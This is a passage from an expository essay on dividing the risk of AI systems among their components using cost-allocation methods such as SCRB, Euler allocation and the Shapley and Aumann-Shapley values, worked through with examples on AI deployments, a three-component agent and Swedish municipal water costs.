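| Kävlinge | 10.91 | 0.82 | 3.19 | 7.30 | 5.62 | 6.61 |
| Lund | 15.88 | 6.40 | 8.22 | 6.87 | 10.90 | 10.37 |
| Malmö | 20.81 | 12.89 | 34.22 | 28.48 | 16.66 | 16.94 |
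| Trelleborg | 21.98 | 14.06 | 7.07 | 12.08 | 17.82 | 19.18 |
| Sum | 108.61 | 61.38 | 83.82 | 83.82 | 83.82 | 83.82 |

Dividing the cost by population would charge Malmö 34.22 million, although it could supply itself for 20.81 million. Ängelholm and Trelleborg, which are far from the main lakes, would pay less than the cost of connecting them. SCRB avoids both problems because every group pays more than its separable cost and less than its standalone cost.

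SCRB can still overcharge several participants taken together. Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund could build their own system for 27.26 million, but under SCRB they pay a total of 29.80 million. SCRB counts only what each group adds individually. The separable costs of Malmö and Trelleborg, 12.89 million and 14.06 million, sum to 26.95 million, but connecting both adds 34.87 million, because either one is cheap to serve once the pipes reach the other. The Shapley value also overcharges Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund, but by less, 0.43 million.

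SCRB has a more serious flaw in how it handles cost overruns. Suppose the joint system costs 4 million more than planned, while the cost of every smaller system stays the same. Kävlinge's bill then falls by 160,000 kronor. The overrun raises each of the six groups' separable costs by the full 4 million, so total separable costs rise by 24 million and the remainder left to divide shrinks from 22.44 million to 2.44 million. Kävlinge's separable cost rises from 0.82 million to 4.82 million, but its share of the remainder, which had been the largest, falls from about 4.8 million to about 0.6 million. Young and colleagues conclude that SCRB may be one of the worst methods in terms of fairness, even though water planners in several countries used it. The Swedish municipalities divided their costs by population.

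An AI company could meet the same problem if a new kind of incident appeared only when all its components ran together. The problem does not arise in the agent example, where ten more incidents that require all three failures would raise every team's SCRB share, to 32.5, 15 and 22.5. But this result depends on the example's figures, so a company would have to check its own system before promising teams that their shares would never fall when total risk rose.

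### Charging in order of arrival

Another method charges each component once, when it arrives, for the risk it adds to the components already there. Tijs and Driessen show that these charges always sum exactly to the total, because each calculation starts where the previous one stopped. They also show that the method is not anonymous, meaning a participant's charge can depend on its place in the order as well as on its costs.

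If deployment A launches first, it is charged 3 and B is charged 2. If B launches first, it is charged 4 and A is charged 1. Similarly, town C pays $1.5 million for its water if it is the first of the three towns to sign up, and $0.3 million for the same water if it is the last.

A component added later is charged less when there are savings to share, but more when failures compound. If the agent's components switch one at a time from perfect to actual performance, the planner adds 10 to the risk if it switches first and 60 if it switches last.

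No company starts with perfect components, of course, so a real launch history would use absence as the reference state. Suppose the company launched the planner with no safeguards, and that today's permission layer and today's filter each stop nine in ten of the failures that reach them. The total at launch would have been

$$10 + 20 \times 10 + 30 \times 10 \times 10 = 3{,}210.$$

Adding the permission layer first cuts the total to 510 incidents, and adding the filter then cuts it to 60. The permission team gets credit for preventing 2,700 incidents and the filter team for preventing 450. If the filter is added first, the total falls to 330 and then to 60, so the filter team gets credit for 2,880 and the permission team for 270. The final system is the same either way, but the permission team's credit is ten times larger when its layer is added first.

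A launch order is also hard to define for software that changes every few weeks. If the filter team replaces its model, someone has to decide whether the new filter keeps the old one's place or moves to the end of the order, and they can't determine that from the incident data.

### Decisions about one component

Unadjusted marginal contributions are the right tool for deciding whether to add, remove or replace one component while everything else stays the same. Perold (2005), in *Capital Allocation in Financial Firms*, recommends valuing a new project this way, by subtracting a capital cost that reflects its marginal contribution to the whole firm's risk.

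Suppose each $1 million of total risk costs the company in the deployment example $100,000 a year, and deployment A earns $150,000 a year before this cost. Closing A would lose $150,000 and save $100,000, so the company should keep it. But A would appear to lose money if the company charged it about $167,000 for its rescaled share of 1.7, or $200,000 under SCRB. A manager who closed A because of either charge would leave the company $50,000 a year worse off.

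Merton and Perold warned about this kind of mistake. *Capital Allocation* (Erel, Myers and Read, 2007) quotes them as calling full allocation "generally not feasible" and saying that attempting it can significantly distort how profitable a business appears. On their view, the 2 that the deployments' contributions don't cover belongs to the company as a whole, and the company should not charge any team for it.

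But a marginal contribution is valid for only one decision at a time. Suppose deployment B earns $250,000 a year. Closing B alone would save only $200,000, so B passes the test as well. Together, the deployments earn $400,000 and their joint risk costs $500,000. Closing only one would leave the company $50,000 worse off, but closing both would leave it $100,000 better off. Somebody has to test the pair together, because the loss doesn't show up in either team's figure.

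Redundant safeguards are the more dangerous case. With a second, independent filter, the agent's total is 15 incidents. Removing either filter raises the total to 60, so each one prevents 45 incidents when the other is in place. Removing both raises the total to 510, far more than the 105 obtained by adding 45 for each filter to the original 15. A company planning to cut several safeguards therefore has to compute the total with all of them gone.

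Economists still disagree with Merton and Perold about whether a firm should allocate all its capital. Erel, Myers and Read argue that it should, and *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies* (2017) takes the same position for insurers, because marginal contributions add up to the firm's total capital. Merton and Perold measure the effect of removing a whole business, while their critics measure the effect of growing or shrinking it slightly. Tasche shows that the contribution found by removing a whole business is never larger than the one calculated from small changes, provided the risk measure reflects the benefits of diversification and scales with size.

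## Dividing the total with Euler allocation

Euler allocation is based on small changes, the approach Merton and Perold's critics took. A component's share is its size times the rate at which total risk grows with that size. In the deployment example, these shares sum to the total without rescaling, but in the agent example they add up to more than the total, just as the marginal contributions do.

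### Euler's theorem

Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the sizes of the two deployments relative to today, so that both are now 1. At other sizes the total risk is

$$R(u_A, u_B) = \sqrt{9u_A^2 + 16u_B^2}.$$

Doubling both sizes doubles this total, and multiplying both by any positive number $h$ multiplies the total by $h$:

$$R(hu_A, hu_B) = h\,R(u_A, u_B).$$

Mathematicians call a function with this property homogeneous of degree 1. Euler's theorem, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, follows from differentiating both sides with respect to $h$ and then setting $h = 1$:

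$$u_A \frac{\partial R}{\partial u_A} + u_B \frac{\partial R}{\partial u_B} = R.$$

Each term on the left is one deployment's Euler share. The slope of $R$ in $u_A$ is $9u_A/R$, which is 9/5 today, so A's share is 1.8. B's share is 16/5, or 3.2, and the two sum to 5. Growing each deployment by 1% shows the same result without calculus. Growing A alone raises the total by about 0.018, growing B alone raises it by about 0.032, and growing both raises it by 0.05, which is 1% of 5.

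When standard deviation is the risk measure, the general formula is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(L_i, L)}{\sigma(L)},$$

where $L_i$ is the component's loss, $L$ is the company's loss, and the covariance measures how much the two vary together. A deployment therefore gets a large share if its bad years tend to be the company's bad years. With a correlation of −0.5 between the deployments, the Euler shares are 0.83 for A and 2.77 for B. Rescaled marginal contributions gave −6.7 and 10.3 for the same case.

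Euler shares can also be negative. A's share is negative when the correlation is below −0.75, because growing A slightly would then reduce the company's risk. In *A New Approach to Risk Attribution and Its Application in Credit Risk Analysis*, Frei (2020) considers a negative share reasonable for a division that lowers overall risk.

Euler shares lie between the marginal contributions and the standalone risks:

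| Deployment | Marginal contribution | Euler share | Standalone risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.8 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Tasche proves that a component's marginal contribution never exceeds its Euler share, and that its Euler share never exceeds its standalone risk. Both results require a smooth risk measure that is homogeneous of degree 1 and subadditive, which means that combining losses never produces more risk than the sum of their separate risks. If the company built up deployment A from nothing alongside B, the first small piece would add almost no risk, and each later piece would add more. The last piece adds risk at a rate of 1.8, which is A's Euler share. Closing A removes all the pieces, and their average rate is 1, which is A's marginal contribution.

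For the 100 independent deployments in the earlier example, each Euler share is 0.1, about twice its marginal contribution, and the shares sum to the total of 10.

### Deciding which deployment to grow

Return on risk-adjusted capital is a business's expected profit divided by the capital that covers its risk. Suppose A is expected to earn $300,000 a year and B $500,000, and that profits grow in proportion to size. The company then earns $800,000 on a risk of $5 million, a return of 16%. Each deployment's return depends on how the company divides that $5 million between them.

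| Method | A's share | B's share | A's return | B's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1.8 | 3.2 | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| SCRB | 2 | 3 | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Proportional to standalone risk | 2.14 | 2.86 | 14.0% | 17.5% |

Euler allocation correctly shows that A is the better one to expand, while the other two methods make B look better. Growing A by 10% would raise the company's return very slightly, to 16.01%, and growing B by 10% would lower it to 15.96%.

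Tasche proves that no other charge can be relied on to do this. Let $M$ be the company's profit and $R$ its risk, and let $\mu$ and $g$ be the rates at which profit and risk increase as one business grows. If the business grows by a small amount $h$, the company's return becomes

$$\frac{M + h\mu}{R + hg},$$

which is higher than before exactly when $\mu/g$ exceeds $M/R$ (for positive $g$). A manager who divides the profit $\mu$ by $g$ will therefore always get the right answer. With any other charge, there is some level of profit at which the business appears to beat the company's average although expanding it would lower the company's return, or the reverse. The only charges that work for every possible set of profits are the slopes themselves, which together form the gradient.

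Euler's theorem also holds in reverse. If the slopes multiplied by the sizes add up to the total at every combination of sizes, the function must be homogeneous of degree 1. Tasche concludes that correct growth signals and full allocation are compatible if and only if the risk measure is homogeneous of degree 1.

Other researchers have derived the same shares in different ways. Tasche cites Denault, who used game theory, and Kalkbrener, who started from the requirement that no share exceed the standalone risk. He also cites Schwaiger's criticism that the method does not suit large institutions with decentralised risk management, where one business's share can change because another business has grown.

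Euler shares are a guide only to small changes. In an earlier example, deployment A earned $150,000 a year and each $1 million of total risk cost the company $100,000. A's Euler charge would be $180,000, so A would appear to lose money. The company would gain about $3,600 a year by shrinking A to 77% of its present size, but closing A would still be a mistake. In *A Theory of Risk Capital*, Erel, Myers and Read (2013) agree with Merton and Perold that derivative-based shares, including their own, cannot show whether to add or drop a whole business. They say that a firm has to recalculate the shares after any large change.

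### Shares of the worst years

For expected shortfall, the Euler share is a simple average. The company takes its worst 1% of years and averages each deployment's loss over those years:

$$\text{share}_i = E[L_i \mid L \ge q],$$

where $q$ is the loss that the company exceeds in only 1% of years. These averages sum to the company's expected shortfall because the deployments' losses sum to the company's loss in every year.

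With the average losses used earlier, $10 million for A and $15 million for B, A's share is $14.8 million and B's is $23.5 million, which add up to the company's expected shortfall of $38.3 million. A's share is less than its standalone expected shortfall of $18.0 million because A's worst years are often not the company's worst years.

*Some properties of Euler capital allocation* (2024) recommends using the same risk measure to divide the total as to measure it. If the company measured its total by expected shortfall but divided it in proportion to the standard deviation shares, A would get 13.8 instead of 14.8. A gets less because standard deviation ignores average losses, and A accounts for 40% of the average loss but only 36% of the variability.

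Banks also use value-at-risk, which is the threshold $q$ itself. A component's share is then its average loss in years when the company loses exactly $q$, but in a continuous model such a year has probability zero. Frei describes the common workaround of averaging over years when the loss is close to $q$. A wider range makes the shares steadier but less accurate. *Avoiding zero probability events when computing Value at Risk contributions* (Koike, Saporito and Targino, 2020) rewrites the share as a ratio of averages over events with positive probability. In the paper's experiments, this estimator had less bias and variance than standard simulation.

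Even expected shortfall depends on very few observations. If the company simulates 1,000 years, only ten of them fall in the worst 1%, and the estimate of A's share will typically be wrong by about 0.8. With value-at-risk based on the single simulated year at the threshold, the typical error is about 2.4. That is half the difference between A's expected-shortfall share and its average loss, which is 4.8. Both error figures assume normally distributed losses, and the errors would probably be larger for an AI system with rare disasters. Tasche cites research by Yamai and Yoshiba that found estimates of both kinds of share very volatile. One remedy he mentions is importance sampling, which simulates bad years more often than they occur and then corrects for their extra frequency.

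Sometimes the slope does not exist. Suppose a company considers only two equally likely scenarios and measures risk by the average loss in the worse half of cases, which here is the loss in the worse scenario.

| | Loss in A | Loss in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Scenario 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

If A grows slightly, scenario 1 becomes the worse one, and total risk rises at a rate of 8. If A shrinks slightly, scenario 2 becomes the worse one, and total risk falls at a rate of only 3. Total risk therefore has no single slope with respect to A at today's sizes. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) shows that expected-shortfall contributions can still be defined at such points. In this example, the company could use the losses from either scenario or a weighted average of the two, and the shares would still sum to 10. But A's share could be anything from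 3 to 8, and the choice would be arbitrary. This problem is more likely when an organisation estimates extreme harm from a handful of imagined catastrophes than when it uses thousands of varied simulations.

### Why the agent's shares sum to 140

In the agent example, a component's size is its failure rate $x$. The Euler share of each component is its failure rate times the slope of the total in that rate:

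| Term | Planner | Permission layer | Filter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10\,x_P$ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| $20\,x_P x_F$ | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| $30\,x_P x_T x_F$ | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Euler share | 60 | 30 | 50 | 140 |

Each incident again counts once for every component that had to fail. Doubling all three failure rates raises the total from 60 to 20 + 80 + 240 = 340, which is more than double. The total is therefore not homogeneous of degree 1, and the theorem does not apply.

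These shares equal the marginal contributions. The total is linear in each failure rate when the other two stay fixed, so its slope is the same from today's rate down to zero. Multiplying that slope by today's rate gives exactly the number of incidents that a perfect component would prevent. In the deployments example, the two results for A differed (1.8 and 1) only because the total risk rises along a curve.

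Euler's theorem also covers functions that are homogeneous of degree $k$, meaning that doubling all the inputs multiplies the function by $2^k$. The shares then sum to $k$ times the total. If every incident required all three components to fail, the organisation could divide every share by 3. But the agent's incidents require one, two or three failures, so no fixed divisor works. Today the shares sum to 2.33 times the total, and if every team halved its failure rate, the multiple would be 1.91. The organisation could recalculate the divisor each time, but that would be the same as rescaling the marginal contributions and would have the same faults. Frei points out that the economic justification for Euler allocation fails when losses depend non-linearly on their causes.

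Measuring size by the number of tasks does not help either. The total is homogeneous in the number of tasks, because twice as many tasks would produce twice as many incidents. But every task passes through the same agent, so the organisation cannot double the planner's tasks while leaving the filter's unchanged, and the total therefore has no separate slope for each component.

An organisation with a small amount to spend on improvements can still use the individual slopes, as long as it does not treat them as parts of a budget. The slopes show that a 1% reduction in the filter's failure rate would prevent about 0.5 incidents per million tasks, compared with 0.3 for the permission layer.

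### A proposal to use Euler allocation for AI safety

The web page *Euler Allocation* proposes dividing an AI system's risk this way. It is part of an online framework for managing the risk of delegating tasks to AI. According to *About This Site*, Ozzie Gooen was the main author and wrote the framework in a few days with substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude. Gooen has worked on forecasting at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. He presents the framework as exploratory and warns that its formulas are illustrative and some details may be wrong.

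Gooen writes that the method "directly transfers to AI safety" if the risk measure is the probability of system-level harm and each subsystem's marginal effect can be computed. The agent example meets a similar condition, since it measures expected incidents and every slope is easy to compute, but the shares sum to 140 instead of 60.

The framework's own example has the same problem. It divides an annual budget of $10 million among divisions and teams, with $2 million going to code generation. Of that, a coordinator gets $500,000, a code generator $800,000, a verifier $400,000 and a human approval gate $300,000. The names suggest that bad code does damage only when the generator writes it and both the verifier and the human miss it. If so, the expected damage depends on the product of three failure rates. If that damage were $2 million, the Euler formula would assign $2 million to each of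 these three components, or $6 million in all. Gooen chose the four smaller figures to add up to $2 million, and they do not follow from the formula.

Gooen acknowledges that the method needs a homogeneous risk measure and that finding one for AI is a challenge. In *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, he repeats that the measure would have to be homogeneous of degree 1 in the components' contributions. He also notes that in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, probabilities multiply wherever several things have to fail together. This multiplication is why homogeneity fails.

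A different risk measure is unlikely to solve the problem. If an agent had only the third kind of incident, $30\,x_P x_T x_F$, the cube root of this expression would be homogeneous of degree 1, and each component would get exactly a third of it. But halving every failure rate would then appear to halve the risk, when it would prevent seven incidents in eight. With several kinds of incident, no such root works. Any measure that is homogeneous of degree 1 in the failure rates cannot show how quickly joint failures increase with those rates, which an organisation needs to know when setting a safety budget.

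Gooen also correctly notes that tiered schemes such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels lack the smoothness that Euler allocation requires. But smoothness isn't enough, because the agent formula is smooth everywhere and Euler allocation still fails for it. In the framework's *Introduction*, he defines delegation risk as the probability of each kind of harm times its damage, summed over all kinds. Euler allocation can divide this sum exactly among kinds of harm, just as the agent's 60 incidents divide into 10, 20 and 30, but it can't divide it among the components that jointly cause each kind.

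### Repairs for non-linear risks

Insurers have a milder version of the problem. The deployment example assumed that doubling a deployment doubles its loss in every outcome. This doesn't hold for an insurer that sells twice as many policies, because the new customers' accidents are mostly independent of the existing customers' accidents. Erel and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling assumption is also wrong when a business grows by adding diversifying assets.

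If mistakes affected each user of the two deployments independently, doubling a deployment would double its variance instead of its standard deviation. The total risk would be

$$R = \sqrt{9u_A + 16u_B}.$$

It is still 5 today, but the Euler shares are now 0.9 and 1.6, which sum to only half of that.

In *Capital allocation for portfolios with non-linear risk aggregation*, Boonen, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2016) repair this by changing what a fraction of a business means. They treat half of deployment A as a half stake in all of A's existing losses, instead of as a deployment with half as many users. Total risk is then homogeneous again, and the shares return to 1.8 and 3.2. For risk measures such as standard deviation and expected shortfall, they prove that these shares never assign any part of the company more risk than it would have if it operated alone. Insurers often use these shares already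 because they incorrectly assume that losses scale in proportion to the size of the business, and the proof gives them a better reason.

The repair has several drawbacks. Other shares now pass this test too. In the example, any share between 1 and 3 for deployment A would pass. The shares are also less useful as a guide to growth. In the model that Boonen and colleagues use, growing every business in proportion never lowers the return on capital, because each new policy brings some diversification. The shares can therefore only guide a shift from one business to another while total capital stays fixed. With value-at-risk, there may be no allocation that passes the test.

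Boonen and colleagues still assume that the company's loss is the sum of the losses in its businesses. This is the more serious limitation for the agent, because the planner, the permission layer and the filter do not have separate losses to add.

Frei's method handles causes that combine in a non-linear way. In each period, it changes one cause at a time, holding the others at their values from the start of the period, and records the effect on the loss. Adding up these effects over all periods gives one figure for each cause. The sum of the figures approximates the loss, and Euler allocation can then divide the risk of that sum among the causes.

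Frei tested the method on a portfolio of loans whose defaults depended on two economic factors. The factors' shares missed the total expected shortfall by 25.6% on average when a single step covered the whole year. The error fell to 5.5% with 26 steps and to 3.9% with 253 daily steps.

For the agent, if all three failure rates rise from zero to today's level in one step, the method assigns only 10 of the 60 incidents, because it measures each component's effect while the other two never fail. With two equal steps it assigns about 31 incidents, and with ten about 54. As the steps get smaller, the unassigned remainder approaches zero and the shares approach the Aumann-Shapley value, which adds up each component's marginal effects as all the failure rates rise together.

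Real software does not change in such small steps. Frei's proof that the error vanishes requires the causes to move continuously and their random movements to be uncorrelated. Failure rates jump when a team releases a new version, and one update to a shared base model can change both the planner and the filter at once. Suppose a single update doubles all three failure rates to today's level. The total rises by 46.25 incidents, from 13.75 to 60, but the three separate effects sum to only 26.25. The other 20 incidents come from the joint change, and the method assigns them to no component. Frei accepts this kind of remainder and reports it separately as cross effects. A company could do the same when explaining its risk, but it would still need to make someone responsible for those 20 incidents.

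The shares also depend on the order in which the components' failure rates changed, so two companies with identical agents today could assign different shares to the same components.

### Deployments that share a model

Euler allocation fits AI best where a company runs many deployments whose losses add up. Each deployment's owner can make it larger or smaller, and the company can estimate how the losses vary together. If the company also uses a homogeneous risk measure, such as standard deviation or expected shortfall, the shares will sum to the total risk and show which deployment to expand.

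The method is particularly good at revealing a shared weakness. Suppose the company adds a deployment C with a standard deviation of 3, the same as A's. C runs on the same model as B, so their losses are correlated, with a coefficient of 0.8, while A remains independent of both. The total risk is now 7.29.

| Deployment | Standalone risk | Euler share | Share ÷ standalone risk |
|---|---|---|---|
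| A | 3 | 1.23 | 0.41 |
| B | 4 | 3.51 | 0.88 |
| C | 3 | 2.55 | 0.85 |
| Whole company | 10 | 7.29 | 0.73 |

A and C are equally risky alone, but C's share is about twice A's because C's bad years tend to coincide with B's. Dividing the total in proportion to standalone risk would have given A and C the same share and hidden the dependence on one model.

The last column lists Tasche's marginal diversification indices. Slightly expanding a deployment whose index is below the company's makes the company better diversified. Only deployment A has an index that low. The indices of B and C are higher than the company's, which shows that the company's risk is concentrated in the model they share.

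These shares are only meaningful if each deployment's losses depend on its own size and not on the sizes of the others. If deployment A starts writing records that deployment B acts on, expanding A will also increase B's losses, and the two will behave more like the planner and the filter than like two businesses in a portfolio. A company could still treat the pair as one deployment and use Euler allocation between it and the rest, but it would need another method to divide the pair's share between the two teams.

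## Dividing the total with the Shapley value

Charging components in order of arrival always divides the total exactly, but each charge depends on the component's place in the order. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging the charge over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for cooperating players to divide what they earn together. It works for both running examples because, unlike Euler allocation, it does not need a smooth or homogeneous risk measure.

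With $n$ components, the share of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[R(S \cup i) - R(S)\big].$$

Here $S$ is a set of components that arrive before $i$, and $R(S)$ is their coalition risk. The bracket is the risk that $i$ adds when it arrives, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before it.

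The deployment example has only two orders. Deployment A adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 2. Deployment B adds 4 or 2, so its share is 3. SCRB gave the same shares, as it always does with two components, because both methods then split the saving equally. The Shapley value is therefore no better than SCRB at showing which deployment to expand.

The agent example has six orders. In each one, the components switch one at a time from perfect to their actual performance.

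| Order of arrival | Planner adds | Permission layer adds | Filter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, permission layer, filter | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Planner, filter, permission layer | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Permission layer, planner, filter | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Permission layer, filter, planner | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter, planner, permission layer | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Filter, permission layer, planner | 60 | 0 | 0 |
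| Average | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The three averages sum to 60. Every row also sums to 60, so their average has to.

### Splitting each interaction equally

We can get the same result faster by splitting each group of incidents equally among the components it depends on. The 30 incidents in the last term of the agent formula appear only when all three components are in their real state, so whichever component arrives last adds all 30. Each component is last in a third of the orders, so its share is 10. Similarly, the planner and the filter each get half of the 20 incidents that need both of them to fail.

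| Term | Planner | Permission layer | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10\,x_P$ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $20\,x_P x_F$ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| $30\,x_P x_T x_F$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley share | 30 | 10 | 20 |

An organisation that knows which components had to fail in each incident can therefore calculate the Shapley shares directly from its incident log. If an incident required three components to fail, each of those components' shares increases by a third of an incident.

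Young (1982) gives the general rule in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*. Any set of coalition risks can be broken into interaction terms, one for each group of components. A group's term is its coalition risk minus the terms of all the smaller groups inside it. Each term is divided equally among the components in its group, and a component's share is the sum of the amounts it receives. For the deployments, the terms are 3 for A, 4 for B and 5 − 3 − 4 = −2 for the pair. Half of −2 goes to each deployment, so the shares are again 2 for A and 3 for B.

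### The axioms

Shapley proved that only one method meets four conditions, which *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) restates. In the language of risk, they are:

- **Full allocation:** the shares sum to the total risk.
- **Equal treatment:** two components that add the same risk to every coalition get the same share.
- **Null component:** a component that adds no risk to any coalition gets a share of zero.
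- **Linearity:** if the total combines two kinds of harm, a component's share of the total combines its shares of each kind in the same way.

Linearity is convenient because a company can divide privacy incidents and financial losses separately and add up the results, but it is harder to defend as a matter of fairness. In 1985, Young published a proof that replaces both linearity and the null-component condition with strong monotonicity, which means that if the risk a component adds to each coalition falls or stays the same, its share does not rise. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies full allocation, equal treatment and strong monotonicity.

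The proof uses strong monotonicity only to conclude that a component's share depends on nothing except its own marginal contributions. In the agent example, that is enough to determine all three shares:

1. The permission layer matters only to the last 30 incidents. Its marginal contributions would be the same in an agent that had no other incidents, where all three components would be interchangeable and would get 10 each. The permission layer's share must therefore be 10 here too.
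2. The filter matters only to the last two terms. In an agent with just those 50 incidents, the permission layer would still get 10, and the planner and the filter would be interchangeable, so they would get 20 each. The filter's share must therefore be 20.
3. Full allocation leaves 60 − 10 − 20 = 30 for the planner.

This argument does not use orders of arrival, so a manager who dislikes averaging over hypothetical orders can use it to derive the same shares.

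SCRB violates strong monotonicity, so a cost overrun could lower Kävlinge's bill in the Swedish water study. Under the Shapley value, each of the six groups would pay a sixth of the 4 million kronor overrun, about 670,000 kronor, because each group arrives last in a sixth of the orders.

In the most relevant cases, a company can't avoid the theorem by arguing that it only needs a method for its own kind of system. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) shows that the result still holds if the method only has to cover systems like the agent, where a component adds more risk the more components are already present, or only systems like the deployments, where it adds less.

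*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that strong monotonicity also discourages players from underperforming on purpose. A safety team therefore can't reduce its share by making its component add more risk. But what a component adds depends partly on the others. If the planner's failure rate doubled, the filter's share would double from 20 to 40 even if the filter didn't change.

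### When one component fails a thousand times more often

Equal treatment is the condition most likely to be disputed. Suppose a shopping agent has a browsing tool that accepts a fraudulent page in one task in ten, and a payment check that fails in one task in 10,000. Money is lost only if both fail in the same task. If they fail independently, this happens 10 times per million tasks, and the Shapley value assigns 5 of those losses to each component. The payment team will object that its component fails a thousand times less often than the browsing tool.

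There is a good argument for the equal split. In a million tasks, the browsing tool fails 100,000 times and the payment check fails 100 times, and both fail in each of the 10 tasks that end in a loss. A failure of the payment check is therefore a thousand times more likely to lead to a loss, which exactly offsets its rarity. Halving either failure rate would prevent 5 of the 10 losses.

Comparisons of failure rates also depend on what one counts. In the earlier breakdown of the agent's destructive commands, the planner issued one in 0.3% of tasks and the filter missed 10% of the commands it saw, so the filter's failure rate was about 33 times the planner's. But per million tasks, the planner fails 3,000 times and the filter only 30, because the permission layer stops most of the commands before they reach the filter. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*,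 require that a share not depend on the units used to measure a variable, and a split in proportion to failure rates would break that rule.

The objection is stronger if the payment team is talking about effort. Getting the browsing tool from 10% to 5% probably takes much less effort than getting the payment check from 0.01% to 0.005%, and the payment team may already have done all anyone could reasonably expect. The equal split doesn't reflect this. That hardly matters if the company only wants to explain its losses, but it matters a lot if the shares affect budgets or bonuses.

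Changing the reference state deals with this better than changing the split. Suppose the company decides that a good browsing tool would fail in 1% of tasks and a good payment check in 0.01%, and uses those standards as the reference states. The payment check already meets its standard, so its share is zero. The browsing tool gets 9 of the 10 losses. The remaining loss would occur even if both components met their standards, so the company has to budget for it separately.

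### Weighted shares and preferred orders

Shapley considered unequal splits in his doctoral thesis, and Kalai and Samet's *On weighted Shapley values* (1987) gave them an axiomatic basis. Each component gets a weight, and each interaction is split among its components in proportion to those weights. If the planner had a weight of 2 and each safeguard a weight of 1, the agent's shares would be 38.3 for the planner, 7.5 for the permission layer and 14.2 for the filter.

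Weights are easier to defend when they come from outside the failure data, for instance from the number of teams that a component represents. If the shopping agent's weights were its components' failure rates, the browsing tool would get 9.99 of the 10 losses and the payment check 0.01. If the payment check then began to fail more often, in one task in 1,000, losses would rise from 10 to 100. The browsing tool's share would rise to 99, even if the company updated the weights. The browsing team would bear 89 of the 90 extra losses, although the payment check caused all of them.

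A more general method still averages over orders but treats some as more likely than others. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a theorem by Weber that applies when equal treatment is not required. If a method satisfies full allocation, linearity and the null-component condition, and never assigns a negative share when adding components never lowers the total, it must be an average over orders with fixed probabilities. Allocating risk in the actual order of launch is the extreme case, with all the probability on one order.

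This also clarifies the dispute between the agent's teams. The planner team's argument takes the planner's mistakes as given, which amounts to putting the planner first in every order. With the safeguards in either order after it, the shares are 10 for the planner, 15 for the permission layer and 35 for the filter. The filter team's argument puts the planner last, which gives it all 60. The Shapley value treats every order as equally likely, so it favours neither view. A company that regards one team as the last line of defence has a reason to depart from the Shapley value, but it should probably state that judgment openly instead of hiding it in a set of weights.

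### Growing all the components together

Euler allocation over-counted the agent's incidents because it used the slopes at today's failure rates, where each component's failures multiply the effect of the others'. The Aumann-Shapley value instead averages the slopes as all the components' failure rates rise together from the reference state to today's levels.

Let all three failure rates equal $t$, and let $t$ rise from 0 to 1. The slope of the total in each rate is then

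$$\begin{aligned}
\text{planner:}\quad & 10 + 20t + 30t^2,\\
\text{permission layer:}\quad & 30t^2,\\
\text{filter:}\quad & 20t + 30t^2.
\end{aligned}$$

At $t = 1$ these are 60, 30 and 50, which are the Euler shares. Their averages over the whole path are

$$\begin{aligned}
\int_0^1 (10 + 20t + 30t^2)\,dt &= 10 + 10 + 10 = 30,\\
\int_0^1 30t^2\,dt &= 10,\\
\int_0^1 (20t + 30t^2)\,dt &= 10 + 10 = 20.
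\end{aligned}$$

These match the Shapley shares. They must sum to 60 because the three effects add up to the change in the total at every small step.

For the deployments, the Aumann-Shapley value gives the Euler shares of 1.8 and 3.2 instead of the Shapley shares of 2 and 3. Their total risk is homogeneous of degree 1, so the slopes are the same at every point on the path and averaging does not change them. The method therefore keeps Euler's correct growth signals for the deployments and fixes its over-count for the agent.

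Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two Shapley methods agree exactly when the total is a sum of products in which no variable appears more than once in the same product, plus any functions of single variables. The agent formula has this form. It would no longer have it if, for example, the planner model also reviewed its own commands, and 30 incidents required the planner to fail twice, independently, and the filter to fail once. The term for those incidents would be $30\,x_P^2 x_F$. The Shapley value would split it equally between the two components, 15 each, while the Aumann-Shapley value would divide it by the number of failures required from each, assigning 20 to the planner and 10 to the filter. This difference becomes important if a team can split its component in two.

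The same methods can divide a change between two dates. In an example from Sun and Sundararajan, a firm buys a good abroad. The amount it buys rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the bill rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by its slope at the final values would attribute a total of 130.5 to the three causes. Both Shapley methods divide the 86 exactly, attributing about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. An AI company could use either method to divide a rise in incidents since its last approved release.

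Economists used the Aumann-Shapley value to share costs long before anyone applied it to AI. *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems* (Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984) traces the practice to Billera, Heath and Raanan, who used it to work out telephone billing rates at Cornell University. Billera and Heath, and independently Mirman and Tauman, then proved that Aumann-Shapley prices are the only ones that meet five conditions. The prices cover the cost exactly. If the cost is the sum of two parts, each good's price is the sum of its prices for the two parts. No price is negative if producing more never costs less. Goods with the same effect on cost have the same price, and changing a good's units only rescales its price to match.

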